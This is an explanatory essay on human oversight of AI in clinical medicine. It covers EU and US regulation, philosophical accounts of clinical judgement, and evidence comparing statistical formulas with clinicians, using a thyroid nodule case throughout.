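# Human oversight of AI decisions in medicine: what clinical judgement requires

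## How AI advice enters a clinical decision and what the rules ask of the human

Human oversight of medical AI means that a person, usually a clinician, can check, correct or reject software's advice about a patient. Most of this software is called clinical decision support, which means programs that give a clinician or patient information or advice about a specific patient's care. Some are simple, such as the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Newer ones read scans, estimate a patient's risk of dying after an operation, or write out a likely diagnosis in prose. Lawmakers, hospitals and companies promise that a human will oversee these systems, but they often don't specify what that human has to decide.

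*Clinician in the loop* (David Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) describes an ordinary appointment in which an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormone disorders, examines a patient's thyroid gland with ultrasound and finds a nodule that looks like a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides the AI's recommendation, they have to document the override, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If they override it and the tool was right, the patient's cancer is diagnosed late and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

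The case is hypothetical, but researchers do test such tools on patients. *The human variable* (2026) comments on a clinical trial of human-AI collaboration in diagnosing thyroid nodules. Telling the endocrinologist that the doctor has the final say would be true but not much help, because the endocrinologist needs to know how to use that authority.

### The steps of a clinical decision

The table shows one workable way to divide a clinical decision into seven steps, which makes it easier to see where software comes in. Most of the software examples come from guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of that guidance by the consultancy Innolitics.

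| Step | In the thyroid case | Where software can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Taking a history, scanning the gland | Summarising the record; measuring a nodule on the image |
| Diagnosing | Cyst or possible cancer? | Flagging an image; suggesting diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values |
| Listing options | Biopsy, a later scan, nothing further | Listing treatments that fit a diagnosis and the guidelines |
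| Weighing them | A missed cancer against a needless biopsy | Ranking the options; estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant |
| Choosing | Biopsy or no biopsy | Recommending one antibiotic or one care pathway |
| Acting | Ordering the biopsy, or telling the patient that none is needed | Offering a ready-made set of orders; in an autonomous system, carrying out the action |
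| Answering for the result | Notes, an explanation to the patient, perhaps a lawsuit | Keeping logs that show what the software put out |

The thyroid tool is used only at the diagnosis step, but it affects the later steps. Leaving the nodule alone was the easy option until the tool flagged it, but now takes paperwork and carries a legal risk. The flag makes this option harder to choose, although it contains no information about how the patient feels about needles or about living with a small uncertainty.

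Software that enters a decision earlier can be harder to notice. Suppose a program summarises a patient's record and omits a parent's thyroid cancer. The endocrinologist then diagnoses, weighs the options and chooses without that fact, and never sees a recommendation to override. Similarly, a program might list the options but leave out the best one. A rule that gives the human the final decision on recommendations does not cover either omission.

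### Kinds of tool, and where the human stands

How much an AI tool is regulated depends a good deal on what sort of software it is and who made it, not only on the risk to the patient. A risk score uses data about a patient to estimate the probability of some event. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the scores in emergency departments are often local products that no regulator has reviewed. An image reader checks a scan or slide for signs of disease, and regulators treat it as medical device software. A language model produces text, such as a draft note or an answer to a clinical question, and in primary care it is often a general-purpose product outside device regulation.

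An autonomous device completes a step without waiting for a clinician. *Beyond autonomy*, an article that argues for AI as a teammate to doctors, lists ChestLink, Oxipit's chest X-ray system, as one attempt at this. ChestLink carries the CE mark that products need for sale in the EU. The article gives its sensitivity as 99.9%, so it misses about one in a thousand of the X-rays it should catch, though this figure does not cover false alarms. The article also describes AMIE, a Google system that outperformed primary care physicians in diagnostic dialogue but is not allowed to practise medicine. Autonomy depends on what people permit and how they connect the software, as well as on how well it performs. For example, a simple risk score becomes autonomous if a hospital lets it place orders.

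The usual terms for human oversight of AI come from engineering. The American Medical Informatics Association's diagram *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* shows three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve the AI's output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts without human review.

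In the thyroid clinic, a human in the loop means no biopsy happens until the endocrinologist orders one. A human on the loop could mean that the system books the biopsy and the endocrinologist can cancel it. With the human out of the loop, the system books the biopsy without anyone reviewing it. The flag and its accuracy are the same in all three arrangements, but if the endocrinologist does nothing, the biopsy goes ahead only in the second and third.

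Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the metaphor of a human "in the loop" hides what the human does. In robotics, sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a human supervisor can join this loop. But when a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop", they are only promising to keep them informed, and normally nobody expects that person to act. A doctor with an AI flag on the screen could be in either position. The paper's title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to using such language to show a system in the best possible light.

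Wilson and colleagues would ask whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human's own contribution, and whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or only when instructed. The in/on distinction answers only the second question. In the BMJ case, the endocrinologist seems to have a view of the nodule already when the flag appears. Another clinic could show the flag first, and its doctor would be just as much "in the loop". AMIA warns in its own diagram that a human "check" is not enough and that the timing of the clinician's involvement matters.

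### The EU AI Act

Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The legal texts are looser than this suggests.

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. The central provision on oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026. It is a rule about design. The provider, meaning the company behind the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to:

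- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny, even against other evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The article uses the word "enabled", so the thyroid tool can comply if the endocrinologist is able to understand and override it. The article does not specify grounds for overriding the tool or require a person to look at each output. The oversight measures have to match the system's risk and level of autonomy, so a human on the loop could be enough for some devices.

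Article 14 is more exact about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. It forbids any action on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing and border control. It has no comparable requirement for medicine.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of "deployers", the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who is not allowed to cancel a biopsy lacks the necessary authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety. They remain free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's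 oversight measures. The article does not specify how many outputs one person may oversee, or whether that person must have seen the patient.

It also does not define competence. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, infer that staff need training in AI, since clinicians need to know where a system tends to fail to override it sensibly. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Lawmakers have softened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

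That change came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The regulation also postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 and to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027. Hospitals may still come across older dates, such as the August 2026 deadline that Dennstädt and colleagues gave in June 2026.

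Some AI systems will remain exempt from the high-risk rules even after 2028. A model already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of that model. A private clinic could therefore install a thyroid tool in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

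How the Act will apply to medical devices is also not quite settled. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed largely removing them from the Act. The Council and Parliament decided against that in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's page *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit certain requirements because device law already gives equal protection. The provisions it may limit in this way include Article 14 but not Article 26.

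A separate reform of the device regulations could change more. Taylor Wessing expects this reform to become the main forum for deciding how the two sets of rules fit together, according to its *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

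### The GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions based on the person's explicit consent.

Because of the word "solely", the article would not normally cover the thyroid case, since the endocrinologist decides on the biopsy, however heavily the flag weighed. Wilson and colleagues expect most AI deployments to fall outside the GDPR's protection for the same reason, and they worry that people will then learn very little about how such decisions were made. The exclusion even gives organisations an incentive to place a person somewhere in the process. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says human input must be "meaningful",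 which rules out merely rubber-stamping the AI's output. Wilson and colleagues find that papers, suppliers and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve this. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes them as still under negotiation.

### The US test of independent review

American law uses human review for a different purpose, to decide which software the FDA regulates as a medical device at all. Congress wrote the test into the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on it. The version of 29 January 2026 replaced one issued on 6 January. It is not binding, but developers can read from it how the FDA intends to apply the law. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

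1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the professional does not primarily rely on them.

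The thyroid tool fails the first criterion because it analyses an ultrasound image, so it is a device however well its output is explained. For software that works from the written record, the fourth criterion is often the hard one to meet. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or unusual data for the individual patient.

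When a clinician can review the basis for the software's advice, the FDA relies on that ability instead of reviewing the product as a device. But the criterion only requires the software to make the clinician's review possible, much as "enabled" does in the EU's Article 14. A developer can meet it and still sell to a hospital where nobody has time to read the explanation.

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review and because automation bias increases under urgency. In the FDA's examples, a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from data such as blood pressure and smoking can escape active regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA does not define "time-critical" for cases in between, as the law firm Covington points out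 in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The 2026 guidance also relaxed the third criterion. Previously, software outside device regulation could offer only a list of treatments, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Now the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For instance, a program may name one antibiotic for the doctor to consider. In terms of the steps above, this moves the software from listing options to choosing one. Instead of picking from a list, the doctor only has to agree, and must think of any alternatives unprompted.

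The FDA adds in several of its examples that a professional should review, revise and finalise the output. It does not say what the professional should compare the output with, or how to show afterwards that the review took place.

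## What clinical judgement is

Clinical judgement, the usual name for what a professional brings to such a review, means deciding what to do for a particular patient when rules and data do not settle the matter. Philosophers and clinicians disagree about what it consists of. Some describe it as wisdom about what is worth doing, some as trained perception, and some as caring about the outcome, which calculation does not involve. In some seventy years of comparisons by psychologists, simple formulas have usually predicted what will happen to a person at least as well as clinicians have. A hospital that wants a human to oversee its AI needs to know which of these things it wants from that person.

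### Practical wisdom

The oldest account comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to deliberate well about how to act, from scientific knowledge, which concerns what is always so, and from craft, which is skill in making things. Practical wisdom requires knowing particulars as well as general truths. In his example, someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who only knows that chicken is good for you. Particulars take experience to learn, so he thought a young person could be good at geometry but not yet practically wise.

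Aristotle treated medicine as a craft with a fixed goal. He wrote that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. In *A Philosophical Basis of Medical Practice* (1981), the physician Edmund Pellegrino and the philosopher David Thomasma argued for a more demanding goal, a healing action that is both technically right and good for one particular patient. Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions: what is wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. An ultrasound scan helps the endocrinologist work out what is wrong, and a textbook lists what can be done. What should be done depends partly on how the patient feels about living with a small chance of cancer.

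Kathryn Montgomery, a literary scholar who worked in medical schools, studied how doctors reason in practice. In *How Doctors Think* (2006), she argued that they fit the patient's story to cases they remember rather than deducing treatments from biology, and that they rely on maxims that conflict. For example, students learn to suspect common diseases first but also never to miss the rare dangerous one, and they have no further maxim for deciding which to follow with a particular patient.

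Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that to apply a rule, you must recognise that the case falls under it. If you need a second rule for that, you must recognise that the second rule applies, and so on without end. At some point you just have to see that the case fits. Kant thought people could practise this ability but not learn it from instruction, and one of his examples was a physician who knows many excellent rules but still makes mistakes in applying them. A guideline might tell doctors to biopsy suspicious nodules, for example. A scoring system can replace "suspicious" with features such as an irregular margin, but someone still has to decide whether a particular margin is irregular.

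Kant's argument shows that a written guideline can't do the whole job. It leaves open what sort of thing could do the rest.

### Skill that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up his view of skill as "we can know more than we can tell". His book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student attending a course on chest X-rays. At first the student sees only ribs, the shadow of the heart and some blotches, while the experts seem to be discussing things that aren't there. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see the lungs, though nobody has given a definition that could have taught the same thing.

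The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, turned this kind of observation into a theory. They described five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Novices follow rules, whereas experts mostly see what to do without consulting any. Their *Mind over Machine* (1986) used the theory to criticise the AI of the day, which ran on rules that programmers had extracted from experts. Patricia Benner had already applied the five stages to nursing in *From Novice to Expert* (1984), with accounts from nurses who sensed that a patient was getting worse before the measurements changed.

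Research on nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit gives such accounts some support. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how the nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how they did it. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and compiled a list of the cues they had used. Some of the cues were new to the medical and nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and a new colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital, then created a programme to teach new nurses the early signs.

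The nurses' knowledge was tacit, but with effort other people could write much of it down. The Dreyfus brothers' argument works best against programs built from rules. A modern image-reading program learns from thousands of labelled scans, which is closer to how Polanyi's student learned than to how a 1980s program worked.

### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued on moral grounds that some tasks should be left to humans. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he granted that computers might one day make psychiatric judgements, but argued that people should not give them such tasks, because these require wisdom and nobody knew how to make a computer wise.

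In his 2019 book *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a related distinction between reckoning, the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and judgement, which is something more. The University of Toronto, where he taught, describes judgement on its page about the book as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". On this definition, a program could get every diagnosis right and still lack judgement, because it has no commitment to the patient.

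In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023) calls Smith's conception of judgement highly idealised. She argues that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but that its implications for when and how to use AI are less clear than Smith suggests. This seems right for hospitals, because a doctor at the end of a night shift may also fall short of dispassionate, deliberative thought, and the hospital still has to choose who or what reads the next scan.

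A more practical version of the distinction assigns prediction to the machine and judgement to the doctor. For *AI in medical diagnosis* (2024), Göndöcs and Dörfler interviewed 17 dermatologists about diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer. The sample was small, and 11 of the 17 worked at the private clinic where Göndöcs is operational director. Göndöcs and Dörfler conclude that a diagnosis involves both prediction and judgement, which a doctor working alone mixes together. With AI, the machine makes the prediction and the doctor's judgement builds on it.

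The split is not complete, because the thyroid tool from the BMJ case does more than report a probability. It flags the nodule as "highly suspicious", and the developer had to choose the probability at which that flag appears. A lower threshold leads to more needless biopsies but fewer missed cancers, so the developer has already weighed one harm against the other before the endocrinologist sees the result.

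### Does a human have to supply the judgement?

Put together, these accounts yield an argument for human oversight:

1. Rules do not apply themselves. Someone or something has to recognise which rule fits the case.
2. Patients differ in ways that their records omit.
3. Choosing a treatment means ranking values, such as a longer life against a more comfortable one.
4. So treating patients well requires judgement.
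5. So a human must supply that judgement.

The last step doesn't follow without a further premise, either that only humans can supply the judgement or that only humans should. Aristotle and Kant had no reason to defend such a premise, since humans were the only candidates.

Language models now work through unfamiliar cases described in ordinary prose, without anyone having written a rule for the case. This weakens the claim that only humans can recognise which rule fits, which was plausible when programs followed explicit rules. AMIE, the Google system described earlier, outperformed primary care physicians in diagnostic dialogue. *Evaluating Generative AI in Medical Diagnosis*, a news article on a 2025 meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues, reports that generative AI matched non-expert physicians but fell short of experts. The models in that analysis date from around the time of GPT-4 and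 are several generations old, yet they already applied medical knowledge to cases about as well as many doctors.

The gaps in the record are a more serious problem for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) imagine two patients, one recovering and one declining, whose measurements match at a certain moment. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, although one patient is nearly ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A doctor who saw both patients the day before could tell which one was recovering.

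A developer could fix this fault by giving the model the whole series of measurements, and a system that talks to patients can collect information that nobody recorded. The endocrinologist has extra information from taking the history and doing the scan, but a doctor who reviews AI outputs from an office may have only the same record as the model. Whether the human has extra information therefore depends on how the hospital arranges the work.

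Software can show which option best fits a given ranking of values. But the patient's priorities matter most, and neither the software nor the doctor has a special claim to decide them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill describes practical judgement as finding an act that satisfies several principles at once, and the patient's view of a good life is relevant to finding that act.

The claim that only humans should make certain decisions is a better basis for oversight than the claim that only humans can, which is weak and gets weaker as the systems improve. A society may want a person with authority to make those decisions and give reasons for them afterwards, even if a machine would choose equally well. This view, which is close to Weizenbaum's, does not imply that a human reviewer makes the diagnosis more accurate, though hospitals often assume that too.

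### The case for the formula

The strongest evidence against that assumption goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of combining the same facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical or "actuarial" method, someone puts them into a formula or a table of past outcomes. Meehl found about 20 studies comparing the two, and the statistical method did at least as well in nearly all of them.

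In 1941, Wittman tried to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, using a scale that added up 30 ratings from each patient's history and psychiatric examination (described in Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). Among patients who went into remission, the scale's predictions were correct for about 90% and the psychiatric staff's for about 52%. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Many of the 30 ratings were themselves clinical impressions, so the psychiatrists' observations were useful, but the scale combined them into more accurate predictions than the staff did.

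Grove and Meehl also summarise a meta-analysis of 136 studies on health and human behaviour. They counted one method as more accurate only if the difference was large enough to matter, for example 60% correct against 50%. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. Those 8 studies did not cluster in any field or profession. More experienced clinicians did little or no better against the formula. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and they never had less.

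Later reviews also tend to favour statistical methods over clinicians, though less clearly in medicine. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that in a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 52% of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods, 38% were about even and 10% favoured clinicians. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) covers only forecasts of how patients would fare. Discrimination is how often a forecaster gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the event than to one who doesn't. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians, where chance would score 0.5. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the models and 35 favoured the clinicians.

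The models were better calibrated than doctors, meaning that of the patients they gave a 20% risk, for example, closer to 20% had the event. Only four studies compared calibration, and 39 of the 41 studies in the review had a high risk of bias. It is therefore too strong to say that formulas beat doctors at medical prognosis. Doctors seem to be about as good as the models at telling which patients are at higher risk, but probably worse at estimating how high that risk is, which matters to a patient deciding whether to have an operation.

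#### Why formulas do well

Statistical models can be more accurate than clinicians partly because they always weigh the same facts the same way, while a clinician who sees those facts twice may reach two different conclusions. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician from that clinician's own judgements, then gave the clinicians and the models new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The weights in a model don't have to be very good. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), examined formulas with weights that had not been optimised, and Grove and Meehl note that even equal weights do remarkably well.

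Recht adds a mathematical reason. Take 100 patients whose records are identical, 20 of whom will have a complication. A forecaster who sees only the record must give them all the same probability, *p*. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting a complication as 1 and no complication as 0. The average penalty is then

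0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*²

The average score is lowest when the forecast *p* is 0.2, where it equals 0.16. A forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25, and a forecast of zero would score 0.2. The best forecast is the rate of complications among patients with that record, and statistical formulas are designed to estimate such rates. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once people agree to grade by averages, that choice determines which method is best. A clinician with the same information can at best match a perfect formula.

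Recht concludes that the comparison between clinicians and statistical rules favours the rules from the start, because it only covers questions with a few possible answers, data a machine can read, and average success. Meehl accepted most of these limits. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions and never proposed getting rid of them. But the limits have changed since 1954, because language models can now read the notes and letters that once needed a human reader.

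An individual patient has reason to care about averages, though many clinicians object that averages don't apply to a unique patient. Grove and Meehl answer this objection with a story about a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once. The prisoner can choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers or a revolver with five. There is no average over a single game, but anyone who wants to live picks the revolver with one bullet. The story doesn't settle which outcome to average, however, because survival is the obvious choice for the prisoner but not always for a hospital patient.

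Formulas also become outdated. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they lose accuracy within years as patients and treatments change. Kahneman and Klein agree that, for this reason, people must keep supervising algorithms. This supervision means tracking results across many patients, which is different from approving each output.

### The broken leg

Meehl saw one clear exception to his rule. Suppose a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the table and put the chance of a cinema visit near zero. The table doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

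In a 1989 review in *Science*, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned against treating the exception as a general licence to override formulas on the grounds that every patient has something unusual about them. They accepted that real broken legs justify an override, but wrote that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

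Suppose a formula makes a yes-or-no prediction for each of 1,000 patients and gets 900 right. Ten of its 100 errors are broken-leg cases, and a doctor catches all ten and, with good reason, remembers them. The doctor also judges 60 other patients to be exceptions and reverses their predictions, but the formula was right about 54 of them. The doctor has corrected 16 errors and introduced 54, so the number of correct predictions falls from 900 to 862.

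Feeling certain does little to help a clinician tell the two groups apart. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often reflects how well a story fits together, even when the evidence behind it is flimsy. Doctors also rarely find out what would have happened if they had followed the formula. Meehl's answer was to keep count of how often a clinician is right when saying "this one is different".

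Meehl's example also suggests what makes a good reason for an override. The broken leg is a fact that anyone can check, it has a strong and well-understood effect on the outcome, and the formula did not take it into account. In the thyroid clinic, a biopsy of the same nodule last month that found only benign cells would meet this standard, provided the tool had no access to it. The endocrinologist's impression that the nodule looks like a cyst would not, because it is a second reading of the same image. That impression may still be correct, but whether to trust it over the tool's reading depends on how well this endocrinologist reads ultrasound compared with the tool.

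### When to trust a clinician's intuition

Although Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition and Gary Klein the successes of experts such as firefighters, they agreed on when an intuition deserves trust. It does only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

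Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so his hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

Specialties differ a good deal on both conditions, as do tasks within a specialty:

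| Task | Are there regular cues? | Does the clinician learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a patient stable under anaesthetic | Yes, the drugs have well-known effects on breathing and blood pressure | Usually within minutes |
| Reading scans | Yes, for many diseases | Often not, unless someone passes on the result of a biopsy or operation |
| Diagnosing sepsis in children | Weak ones | Partly, but the doctor's own suspicion affects the answer |
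| Predicting suicide over several years | Weak ones | Late or never |

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasted anaesthetists with radiologists because radiologists hear little about the diseases they miss. Yet Sokol and colleagues put the error rate in visual specialties, such as radiology and dermatology, at 1 to 2%, against about 15% in many other areas of medicine. Regular cues may make up for poor feedback on the job, especially as trainees can practise on old scans with known answers. Specialists who seldom hear about their mistakes may also undercount them.

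Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, meets neither condition. Sokol and colleagues explain that the current definition in children requires a suspected or confirmed infection together with signs of failing organs. In practice, an infection counts as "suspected" if a doctor ordered a test for microbes, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and orders the test helps the child meet the definition. This is circular in the same way as the typhoid case, though milder because the doctor isn't making anyone ill. An AI trained on records of these diagnoses learns partly from doctors' suspicions.

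When conditions are poor for intuition, it is often, but not always, better to leave a decision to software. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people in two situations. When cues are weak, an algorithm can detect them and use them consistently. When cues are so reliable that the task is nearly routine, people do worse because their attention occasionally lapses. Skilled clinicians have their best chance of competing with an algorithm between these extremes. Kahneman and Klein also warn that the same person can be expert at some tasks and not others. A psychiatrist may be excellent at noticing how a patient is today and poor at predicting the next five years, while feeling equally sure about both.

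### Three decisions

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Sorting the trace into known patterns is a closed question with machine-readable data, the kind of task Meehl had in mind. Cardiologists can also become skilled at it, because the cues are fairly regular and blood tests or an angiogram often confirm or rule out the diagnosis within hours. Polanyi's account is a good description of how a cardiologist learns to see the pattern, but it is no reason to think software could not learn it.

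A person at the bedside can add mostly facts that the AI lacks and that change how an ECG should be read. A nurse may have swapped two electrodes, or the patient may be shivering. An ECG taken at another hospital ten years ago may show the same odd trace. A cardiologist in another building who sees only the trace would also miss most of these.

For many drugs, a formula calculates the dose from weight, age and kidney function, and a blood test a day or two later shows whether the drug level is right. Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold, and consistency matters a lot, so clinicians should normally follow the formula.

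The exceptions can closely resemble Meehl's example. Doctors usually estimate kidney function with a formula based on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A patient who has lost a leg, or has wasted away during a long illness, produces less creatinine, so the estimate is too high, and so is the recommended dose of any drug that the kidneys clear. A clinician who sees the patient and knows how the formula works has a good, checkable reason to prescribe less.

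Clinical judgement also involves values, though less often. Some cancer drugs can permanently numb the fingers. A pianist might therefore choose a lower dose despite a somewhat higher risk of relapse, and no blood test can show that this choice is wrong.

**Withdrawing life support.** Suppose a man is still unconscious in intensive care a week after his heart stopped. His doctors need to forecast his chances of recovery, and Grove and Meehl's case for statistics applies to this forecast as much as to any other. But the feedback is even worse than in sepsis. If the doctors expect no recovery and switch off the ventilator, the man dies, which seems to confirm the forecast, and nobody learns whether he would have woken up. A model trained on such cases has the same problem, so the doctors' experience and the model's accuracy on past records are both less reassuring than they look.

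Even a perfect forecast would not settle the decision. A 30% chance of surviving with severe disability may be worth taking for one person and unbearable to another. The accounts of practical wisdom are most convincing here, because the doctors and the family have to work out what this man would have wanted and what they owe him. Nobody can later check their choice against a correct answer in the record, as they could with an ECG reading, but others can ask them for their reasons.

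## Reasoning with the patient about an AI recommendation

A patient who is awake can tell doctors what they want, as an unconscious patient's family can on the patient's behalf, and can also ask the doctors why they believe what they do. The ethicists Salloch and Eriksen (2024) argue in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* that this kind of conversation, which they call co-reasoning, should be part of the role of a human in the loop. Clinician and patient test the reasons for a decision together, and the clinician treats the patient as a source of knowledge as well as of preferences.

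Salloch and Eriksen start from the view that regulators leave the human overseer's task vague. Ethics guidelines for AI have a similar gap. They list principles such as fairness, transparency and avoiding harm, and recommend "balancing" them when they conflict, but give no method for doing so. Salloch and Eriksen think both gaps exist partly because nobody has explained how to reason with several principles at once, or who should take part. They build their answer on two ideas that Onora O'Neill developed from Kant.

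### Reasoners as "fellow workers"

Kant compared reason to a court, and to an agreement among free citizens with no dictator over them. O'Neill concludes that reasoning is a social activity. People start with different views and may never agree, so anyone who wants to reason with others must offer reasons that they can follow and challenge. People who do this are "fellow workers". They listen, try to see the point of what others say, and accept valid claims whoever makes them, instead of using power or position to get their way.

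In the thyroid clinic, "the computer says it's suspicious" falls short of this standard, because the patient can only accept or reject it. The endocrinologist could say instead that the tool flagged the nodule because of its uneven edge, but that the nodule seems to be mostly fluid, which usually means a harmless cyst. The patient can respond to these reasons with relevant history. For example, another doctor may have drained fluid from the same lump two years ago. Cysts that collapse after draining can look like cancer on later scans, so this might explain the flag.

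Patients don't need medical training to contribute. In Salloch and Eriksen's account, they help mainly by asking questions and testing their own understanding. Salloch and Eriksen quote the physician Jerome Groopman, who wrote that a few focused questions from a patient can protect a doctor from errors in thinking. They also want patients to help improve the tools. When researchers tested one decision aid, a clinician doubted that patients could grasp the concept of uncertainty. The designers could check this by talking to patients.

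Ji (2026) makes a related complaint in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* about research on human oversight in medicine and other fields. Ji argues that researchers usually ask whether the judge, physician or caseworker still exercises sound judgement, and pay less attention to whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

### How co-reasoning differs from shared decision-making

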